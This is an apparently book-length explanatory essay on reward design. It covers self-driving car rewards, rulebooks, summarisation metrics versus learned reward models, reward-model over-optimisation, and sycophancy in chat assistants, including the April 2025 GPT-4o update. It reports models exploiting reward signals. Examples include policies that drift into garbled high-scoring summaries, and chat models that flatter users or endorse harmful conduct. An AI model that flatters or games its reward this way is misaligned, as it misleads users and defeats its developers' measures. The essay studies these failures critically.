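The researchers compared this with crash rates estimated from US police reports. They took the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a legally drunk driver of that age. The stricter of the two rewards breaks even at about one crash per kilometre, which is 2,000 times the drunk teenager's rate. The junction reward's break-even rate is about nine times that of the stricter one.

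Measuring by distance makes the junction reward look a little worse than it is, because this car drives only at junctions, which are among the most dangerous parts of a trip. Even so, the car crashes at one junction in six, and nobody would let a person drive with that record.

The accepted risk also depends on the time limit. For junctions where the car's view is blocked, the same paper allowed 60 seconds, so a car that stays put loses 3 points instead of 1. If the other totals stay the same, the break-even risk rises from about 17% to about 35%, although the crash is just as bad. The standard crowd reward had a similar fault, since the penalty it needed depended on how long the robot would have to wait.

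The designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000 to demand no more than one crash in 2,000 km, which is roughly the drunk teenager's rate by these figures. One argument against such a large penalty is that a beginner crashes constantly, so it would score best by never moving and would get no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Both seem sensible, but the researchers leave it to future work to show that a car can learn this way.

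### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, watched what the car learned, and adjusted the terms or weights until they liked the result. This might explain why the rewards contain no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed and removed them. It also means nobody knows how the rewards behave in situations the designers didn't watch.

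Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that designing rewards by trial and error extends beyond driving. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used it for their most recent reward. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, each spend an hour designing a reward.

The task was much simpler than driving. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

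When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 participants wrote a reward whose best policy was the right one, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for the reverse. Under this reward, the creature does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, even though the values look reasonable.

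Suppose the food is nine steps away and thirst returns after the average ten steps. The creature earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps out and 1 for a single meal, then loses about 1 on each of the nine steps back. The trip scores about −5, while drinking for the same 19 steps scores 5.7.

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. The CARLA reward looks like the same mistake on a larger scale, because progress earns points on every metre of the trip and a crash happens only once.

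Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 had earlier written a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting, since any earlier reward and any of the three algorithms count, but a separate experiment supports the finding. The researchers tested 5,196 rewards on the same task under different settings of one algorithm, and the resulting rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. The hand-written crowd reward in *SPLC* was similarly sensitive to the choice of algorithm.

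The researchers could tell that most of the rewards were wrong because the grid task has a known correct score. Driving has no such score, so a team writing a driving reward could make the same mistake without finding out. The comparison is limited, since finding food and water on a grid differs from driving on a road, and a driving team would spend more than an hour on its reward.

Some tools help designers look beyond the situations they watch. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes test situations likely to expose a flawed reward. In one such situation, the paper reports, the simulated car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. An ordinary measure of difficulty would have rated that road easy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, but warns that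 the score may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

Finding the faults doesn't always make it clear what to write instead. Progress towards the destination looks like the easiest term, and the obvious formula rewards the fraction of the route completed. Knox and colleagues point out that this formula gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though they would much prefer the second taxi.

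### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

Much of the trouble comes from adding all the terms into one score, because enough progress can then outweigh a collision. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe an alternative called a rulebook, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. It is a set of rules in order of priority, each measuring how badly an outcome violates it. When two outcomes differ on a high-priority rule, the rules below it don't affect which one is preferred.

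Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car, and the car can either brake in its lane and hit him or swerve across a solid line and miss him. If the rulebook ranks the rule against hitting people above the rule about solid lines, the car will swerve, however long it has to spend on the wrong side. With a weighted sum, the designer would have to find a penalty for crossing the line that is large enough to affect everyday driving but small enough to be outweighed here. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked if the designers see no reason to put either first. Censi and colleagues work out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. This should help engineers add local customs without disturbing the rest.

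Under strict priorities, if the top rule measures the probability of a collision, staying parked ranks above every trip, because any trip carries some risk. The rule can instead count a violation only above a certain risk, or only within a certain distance of a person. But then someone has to choose that threshold, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable, just as with the collision penalty.

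### Copying drivers and asking raters

Another way to avoid writing the reward is to copy people who drive well. Training by imitation makes the recorded driver's movements more probable, usually one small step at a time. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) argue in *VL-DPO* that a model can become accurate at this while neglecting things people value, such as yielding to pedestrians and keeping a safe gap. This can happen because success is usually measured by the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. A plan half a metre to the left of the recorded path has the same error whether there is an empty lane or a cyclist on that side.

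*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the self-driving car company Waymo, measures plans against people's ratings instead. It contains 4,021 clips of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling in front of the car. For part of the dataset, trained raters picked three possible five-second paths per clip and scored each from 0 to 10. Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and could take off more when several faults occurred together.

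A new plan that stays close to a rated path gets that path's score. At the three-second mark and at normal road speeds, close means within 1 m sideways and 4 m along the road. Outside these limits the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

People supplied the ratings, but this hand-written formula extends them to plans nobody rated. A car braking for a pedestrian could stop 4 m beyond the end of the approved path and still get the full score. Because the formula has a minimum score, a plan that copies a path rated 1 scores the same as one that copies a path rated 4.

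Even so, the ratings measure something that distance error does not. Across 19 systems on Waymo's leaderboard, the rater score and the distance error were only mildly related. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most of the others.

In *Poutine* (2025), Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues used the ratings to train a model. The model first learned to imitate ordinary driving in Japan and driving in Waymo's rare situations. It then proposed eight plans for each of 479 rated scenes, and training made the plans with higher rater scores more likely. This second step raised the model's score on a hidden test set from 7.91 to 7.99, which put it at the top of Waymo's 2025 leaderboard. A score of 7.84 was still among the ten best published results in October 2026, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026).

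The gain from human ratings was therefore small, and the model would have come first without it. On the validation set, the imitation-trained model already scored 8.12, almost the same as the recorded drivers' paths, which scored 8.13. The drivers' score was well below 10, so the raters often preferred a different path, or the drivers' paths were too far from any that the raters had scored.

Xu, Lin and colleagues compare Poutine with AutoVLA, a similar model tuned on distance error. AutoVLA gained less from tuning and reached a final score of 7.56. The researchers attribute the smaller gain mainly to the choice of reward. This is plausible, but the two models were also trained on different data, and Poutine scored higher than 7.56 before it was trained on any ratings.

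*VL-DPO* replaces the raters with a vision-language model during training. A planning model proposes 12 paths for each scene. The vision-language model looks at the camera images and at overhead drawings of the paths, reasons about the hazards, and picks one path. Direct preference optimisation then tunes the planner on 11 pairs, each setting the chosen path against one of the rejected ones. Tuning raised the planner's rater score by 11.94% and lowered its distance error by 10.01%. The tuned planner also did better than one tuned to imitate the path that human raters had scored highest.

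These are good results, as measured by people's ratings. The pairs are crude, though, because they don't show whether the rejected path was almost as good as the chosen one or would have hit somebody. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues did not want the vision-language model to drive the car itself, partly because large models respond slowly and partly because their individual decisions are hard to interpret. The planner that does drive is still a neural network, so its decisions are also somewhat hard to interpret.

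### What has to stay in writing

Engineers and regulators must be able to check how a car behaves before allowing it on the road. They can read a rule against entering a junction on a red light, test it and argue about its exceptions. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, and they say trusting it blindly is unacceptable when safety is at stake. They suggest running their checks on learned rewards too. An engineer can test whether a reward network scores a crash above a parked car, even if nobody can read the network's weights.

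*LaViPlan* (2025) also warns that training may exploit a learned reward's weaknesses, so it uses a reward that a program can verify, the distance from the recorded path. But the Waymo results suggest that this distance is a poor guide to what raters think of the driving.

Traffic law is also hard to turn into a formula. Knox and colleagues considered using the penalties for breaking the law, but fines, hours in court and time in prison have no common unit, and the rules differ by region. Some sensible rules need exceptions. Xu, Lin and colleagues object to an existing driving score that heavily penalises leaving the road, because a car may reasonably put two wheels off the road to avoid an accident.

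When Knox and colleagues were writing, regulators used measures that covered much less than a full reward would have to. California required companies to report how far their cars drove between disengagements, when the safety driver took over or the autonomous mode switched off. A cautious safety driver who takes over early makes this figure worse while preventing collisions. But regulators need a measure that outsiders can count, even if it doesn't describe good driving in full, and a learned reward can't replace it for that purpose.

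This supports keeping a few explicit limits and leaving finer judgements to people's preferences. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) takes this approach in a program that generates difficult traffic for testing self-driving cars. It separates hard constraints, such as staying on the road, from softer preferences, and uses the preferences to choose among the paths that satisfy the constraints. A planner could do the same, using a short rulebook to exclude unacceptable paths and raters' preferences to choose among the rest.

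Other hybrids use different methods at different stages of training. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) first trains a planner on expert demonstrations and rule-based scores, then on examples labelled as desirable or undesirable. The second stage also keeps a reward for every candidate path, because preference tuning alone tends to be unstable and to drift from the behaviour the planner has already learned.

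Engineers can also keep the formula and let passengers set its weights, as the designers of the café robot did with its seven numbers. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) applies this to driving style. A program first uses recordings of human drivers to find promising weights with little effort, then asks people for their preferences to refine them. The planner's cost function stays explicit, so an engineer can still read it.

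In *HPTP*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) combined hand-written and learned parts within a reward model for predictions of where vehicles will go. People compared sets of predictions for about 1,500 difficult scenes, taking about 20 seconds each, and the researchers trained three reward models on the answers. A model that used only hand-written features, such as distance from the drivable area, predicted people's choices 78.5% of the time, compared with 69% for one that learned everything from the data and 80% for one that used both.

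The combined model's lead of 1.5 percentage points may be chance, but Rahimi and Alahi attribute the purely learned model's weak result to the small number of comparisons. The written features gave the combined model a description of the road that it would otherwise have had to learn from these few human choices. When the researchers tuned a prediction model on the combined reward, its average error at the end of the path fell from 9.28 m to 8.63 m in the difficult scenes and stayed at 1.68 m over the full validation set.

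## Summaries: a written metric against a learned one

Researchers who work on automatic summarisation have had a standard formula for scoring summaries since 2004, so they can test a hand-written objective and a learned one on the same texts. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed comparing a program's summary with a reference summary written by a person and counting what the two have in common. *ROUGE* describes four versions, which count shared words and phrases, longer word sequences, or pairs of words. The simplest version, for a single reference, is

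$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{runs of } N \text{ words in the reference that also occur in the summary}}{\text{runs of } N \text{ words in the reference}}.$$

Suppose someone posts a long account of a family quarrel on Reddit, and the reference summary is "My sister did not invite me to her wedding." That summary has nine words and eight pairs of neighbouring words.

| Summary | Shared words | Shared pairs |
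|---|---|---|
| My sister did invite me to her wedding | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| I was left off the guest list when my sibling got married | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0/8 = 0 |

The first summary is false and the second is right, but the false one scores eight times as high on single words. A list of synonyms would raise the good paraphrase's score a little, because "sibling" could then match "sister", but it would not change the false summary's score, because that summary already uses the reference's own words. Giving extra weight to "not" would fix this example, but "My brother did not invite me to her wedding" is also false and shares eight of its nine words with the reference. A single-word score also ignores word order, so the reference rearranged in alphabetical order gets a perfect score.

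ROUGE can still be useful for measurement. If nobody is optimising for it, a system whose summaries share more words with the references may well be better on average. Training is a harder test of the metric because it searches for whatever raises the score. As Ziegler and colleagues note, Paulus and colleagues had already concluded in 2017 that reinforcement learning on a single metric such as ROUGE can make a model worse.

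### Raters who liked copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on about 60,000 human choices and compared ROUGE scores with raters' preferences. On news articles, the model tuned on these choices averaged 28.7 on ROUGE, and a model trained to imitate reference summaries averaged 31.1, but raters preferred the tuned model's summary for 80% of the articles. On Reddit posts, they preferred the tuned model's summary 97% of the time, although its ROUGE score was again slightly lower.

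The raters weren't obviously right, though. The tuned model mostly copied whole sentences from the text, 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. But for 60% of the news articles, they preferred a program that always copied the first three sentences to the tuned model.

The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and when the researchers checked 30 of the tuned model's news summaries, 29 were accurate, against 19 for the model that imitated references. The raters therefore had some reason to favour copying. But checking whether a sentence appears in the article is also much quicker than judging a summary, and the researchers suspected that some raters did little else. They concluded that the raters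 had evaluated something different from the quality they wanted the model to learn, so people's judgements were still a proxy, as ROUGE had been.

### Sixty-five thousand comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again at OpenAI with more attention to the raters. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which left time to check the work, and they trained the raters and answered their questions. The raters agreed with the researchers on about 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on about 73%, so there was little room for improvement.

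The team used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary headed TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). The team first trained a language model to imitate these summaries. Raters then made 64,832 comparisons between summaries of the same post, and the team used the comparisons for RLHF with a KL penalty. The main policies had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

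Raters preferred the smaller tuned model's summary to the poster's own 61% of the time. They preferred the summary from a model about ten times as large, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. The larger tuned model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better than the smaller one. Its summaries tended to be longer than the posters', which raters generally like, but after a correction for length they would still have preferred them about 65% of the time.

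Beating the reference summaries is less impressive than it sounds, because a TL;DR is often a line someone wrote quickly for strangers. The win over the larger model is more informative. Both models had learned from the same posts, and the smaller one did better because it also learned from people's comparisons of summaries.

The tuned models also summarised news articles without further training, and their summaries were nearly as good as the human-written references. This suggests that the reward model rewarded something more general than the style of a good Reddit post. However, Ziegler's raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference 89% of the time, so news references may also be fairly easy to match.

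### The same task with both objectives

Stiennon and colleagues then compared the two objectives using best-of-$n$ sampling. They had a model write $n$ summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, using ROUGE in one condition and a reward model in the other. Raters compared the selected summaries with the reference summaries. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, because the highest-scoring summary is chosen from more candidates.

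Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selection by the reward models, and its best result was substantially worse. The comparison is unusually clean because both objectives chose among summaries from the same model, with no reinforcement learning algorithm that could favour either. (In the *SPLC* crowd experiments, the choice of algorithm changed which reward appeared best.) ROUGE also had an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use. It can be computed only against a reference, so it scored candidates against a human summary of the same post, whereas the reward models scored them from the post alone.

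The evaluation also favours the reward model because the model's training data came from the same group of raters who later judged the winners, so it may have learned their particular tastes. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous", since it shows that raters like a model's output but not that they are judging the right thing. The close agreement between raters and researchers makes this less worrying here than it was in 2019.

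The team also checked how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary that raters preferred. It did so for about 57% of pairs written by the imitation-trained models, but for only about 50% of pairs written by the tuned model, which is no better than chance. Word overlap can apparently help to separate a poor summary from a passable one, but not two fairly good ones. The remaining differences are presumably in emphasis, omissions and small factual errors, which hardly affect a count of shared words.

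### Pushing the learned score too hard

The learned score also failed when a policy optimized it too strongly. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, letting each move further from the starting model than the last. At first, raters liked the summaries more. Then their ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the summaries with the highest predicted scores were among those raters liked least.

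One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a string of swear words and a plea to change some "policy" that has nothing to do with the post. It mentions his age, the hobby and the delay, so it keeps some of what makes a summary informative, but no rater would choose it over a plain sentence. The reward model had learned from comparisons of ordinary summaries, which did not teach it that such text was bad.

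Measuring this decline exactly would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and called them gold scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

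They measured how far the policy had moved by

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The gold score $R$, set to zero at the start, followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

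Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much real quality each step away from the start adds, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that benefit wears off. Their values depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training data.

With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling is 0.8 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, and returns to zero at a distance of 5. The KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples per prompt, and returning to zero would take about 200 billion. Best-of-$n$ sampling is therefore hard to overdo by accident, at least with these numbers. RL isn't limited in this way, because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

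Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. The smaller reward models' own scores kept rising but did not fit any simple formula well.

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The larger policy started better and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's, although the researchers had expected it to exploit the reward model faster. They tried only two sizes of policy, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so this may not hold far outside that range.

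Gao and colleagues' result for the KL penalty was less encouraging. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it, so adding the penalty was in effect the same as stopping training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is a text's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions of equal spread. Picking the highest-scoring texts then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, so on average only half of the apparent improvement is real. But average true quality still rises with the score.

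Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy starts to produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers far beyond the length at which this was true. The gymnastics summary looks like a stranger case of the same problem.

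The main weakness of the study is that its gold scores don't come from people. It measures the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. The copied news summaries are examples of this second gap, as is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, which Gao and colleagues mention. Stiennon's team had found a similar rise and fall with human raters, so the pattern is probably not specific to the synthetic set-up, but the fitted curves probably understate how much can go wrong.

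### Fluent text with the sign reversed

An over-optimised summary is at least easy to spot. The sign error that led Ziegler and colleagues' story-writing model to produce only sexually explicit text had a worse result in this respect, because the text still read normally. With the bug, training in effect maximised

$$-r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is the usual objective with only the reward model's score $r$ reversed. A reversed reward would usually have led to gibberish, which is useless but fairly harmless. Here the KL penalty still worked normally, so the policy searched among fluent continuations for the ones that raters would like least.

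The reward model itself seems to have worked well. It had learned what raters found worst accurately enough that one wrong sign in the hand-written part of the program led the policy straight to it. The KL penalty gave no protection, because it measures distance from the starting model regardless of whether the change is for better or worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing an idea from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the line. This would have let any rater stop the run.

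### Remedies since 2024

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct preference optimisation also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4 as the judge, quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its start. Gao's RL formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more than it supports that formula. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between quality and distance, but it did not cure over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

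Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons is an older remedy, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate its value. If training covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k.$$

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which nobody had tested at the time. Wolf and colleagues later studied repeated rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that retraining slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink over successive rounds. The formula also predicts shrinking gains.

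Other remedies try to make the reward model harder to exploit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating the reward model's uncertainty, often by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Christiano's team used such disagreements to decide which clips to show to people. Here, disagreement suggests that a score may be unreliable, so training can lower the reward for a response that only some of the models score highly. In synthetic tests this has helped even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. It should work less well against mistakes that all the models share, such as scoring long responses too highly because they learned from the same raters.

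*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists further options, including merging several models into one and separating out the part of the reward that a policy is exploiting. It argues that most such methods still let the policy exploit the same weaknesses during training. Its own method passes information from the policy to the reward model and makes small updates as training proceeds. The paper claims this makes training more robust and raises the best quality it can reach. The idea is sensible, since a fixed reward model fails when the policy changes, but the claim comes from the method's own designers.

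A team still has little guidance on how many comparisons to buy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. The team also can't find the peak by watching the training reward. In Lecture 9 of his course, Lambert explains that the run usually looks healthy and the training reward keeps climbing while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the finished system on human judgements kept out of training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. For summaries, the raters would also need enough time to read the original text, or they may reward copying again.

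## Chat assistants: preferences, flattery and written rubrics

A rater can check a summary against its source text, but usually has no such reference for a chat assistant's reply. Suppose a woman about to put her savings into a bakery asks for help choosing a name, and mentions in passing that the rent will take most of what she expects to earn. A good reply suggests some names and mentions the rent without lecturing her. If she signed the lease yesterday, it is too late to warn her against signing, but advice on renegotiating might help. If she has gone through the figures with an accountant, one sentence about the rent is enough.

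The obvious formulas do badly here. A penalty for agreeing with the user would punish an assistant for confirming that seven eights are 56, and a reward for pointing out risks would fill its replies with trivial warnings, such as ones about flour dust. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as approving of a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for pushing back. The definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify when a situation calls for pushing back, and nobody can list all the conditions.

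### Ranking replies

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next word of internet text. That loss has no term for usefulness. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 on people's judgements and called the result InstructGPT.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good replies to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the contractors wrote many of those replies. The contractors also ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2) with much less effort than comparing each pair separately, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the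 data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They then trained GPT-3 using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in the work on summaries.

People preferred the replies of InstructGPT, a tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This comparison was indirect, based on how often people preferred each model's replies to those of a third model. When contractors compared the 175-billion-parameter versions directly, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions. Training on rankings doesn't explain all of the improvement, because InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations, but replies improved further when training on rankings followed the demonstrations.

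Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks. Many of these tasks, such as classification, have answers that a program can score. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The researchers point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The public collections left out much of what customers wanted because it was hard to score.

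The rankings measured only part of what makes a reply good, though. The contractors had to guess from the prompt alone what each user wanted. They put helpfulness first when ranking replies for training, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Early on, contractors also marked whether replies were potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text.

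The researchers used proxies for honesty. When a task supplied all the information needed, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the tuned models improved on a test of truthful answers. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size, so a model can become much more popular without becoming more truthful.

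### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

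OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals and gives each a weight. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The update also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company doesn't explain what that primary signal was.

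Some invented numbers show how changes can pass separate tests and fail in combination. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply to the baker 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a share $w$ of the total weight, the frank reply scores higher only when

$$0.7(1-w) + 0.6w > 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w,$$

which means when $w$ is below 0.4. Two changes that each shift a quarter of the weight towards what users like would both look harmless in separate tests. Together they bring $w$ to 0.5, and the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The primary signal still favours frankness by the same margin as before.

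OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required before launch tracked sycophancy. It also tried the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also part of the new reward. This made the trial less independent, since a model trained to win users' approval should do well when approval is measured.

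Experienced staff also talk to each new model before a launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. This feeling was tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and OpenAI gave such a vague objection little weight compared with good test results and happy users. It launched the update and later said that this was the wrong decision.

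By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from its monitoring, including user feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### Approval is a proxy too

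In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about a reply when it arrived. The baker might give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls her plan inspired, and not learn about the rent until months later.

Fresh comparisons would have helped with the over-optimised summaries, because raters disliked them. But users in OpenAI's trial liked the new GPT-4o, so collecting more of the same feedback could have strengthened the flattery. Correcting the flattery requires another source of judgement, such as people who see how a conversation turns out or who weren't being flattered themselves. InstructGPT's contractors sometimes misjudged what the user wanted, but they ranked replies to other people's prompts, so any flattery wasn't directed at them.

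*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference between liking a reply and benefiting from it. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chat model for eight rounds. Half got a model that readily endorsed their actions, about as often as commercial models did, and half got one that didn't. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

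The experiment measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not their later behaviour. But it gives developers good reason to distrust quality ratings from users asking about their own conduct, because in this setting those ratings would have favoured the worse adviser.

### How often models flatter

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than people, whose rate was 39%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models' replies contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases. In response to statements about harmful conduct, including deception and irresponsibility, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

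The rates for general advice and harmful conduct cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. In the advice set, a typical model gave about 885 such replies to 3,027 questions, so most of its replies took no clear side. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, and probably reflect American norms. These limits don't easily explain the Reddit result, because the readers' verdict was clear and the models contradicted it half the time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and reported that overall the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

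Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the replies. The objection applies more to the counts of endorsements than to the experiments, in which participants rated the replies themselves. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) answers part of it with eight questions that its researchers validated on human raters and then had language models apply to 838 conversations. Another way to depend less on a grader is to give a model the same quarrel told from each side and check whether it sides with the narrator both times. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses such paired stories to compare chat apps with direct access to the models behind them.

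Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 to 2026 on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. They recorded in advance whether the user's claim in each message was sound, so models were not penalised for agreeing with sound claims. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so the high rates were avoidable, at least in this test. The rate averaged 34.2% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

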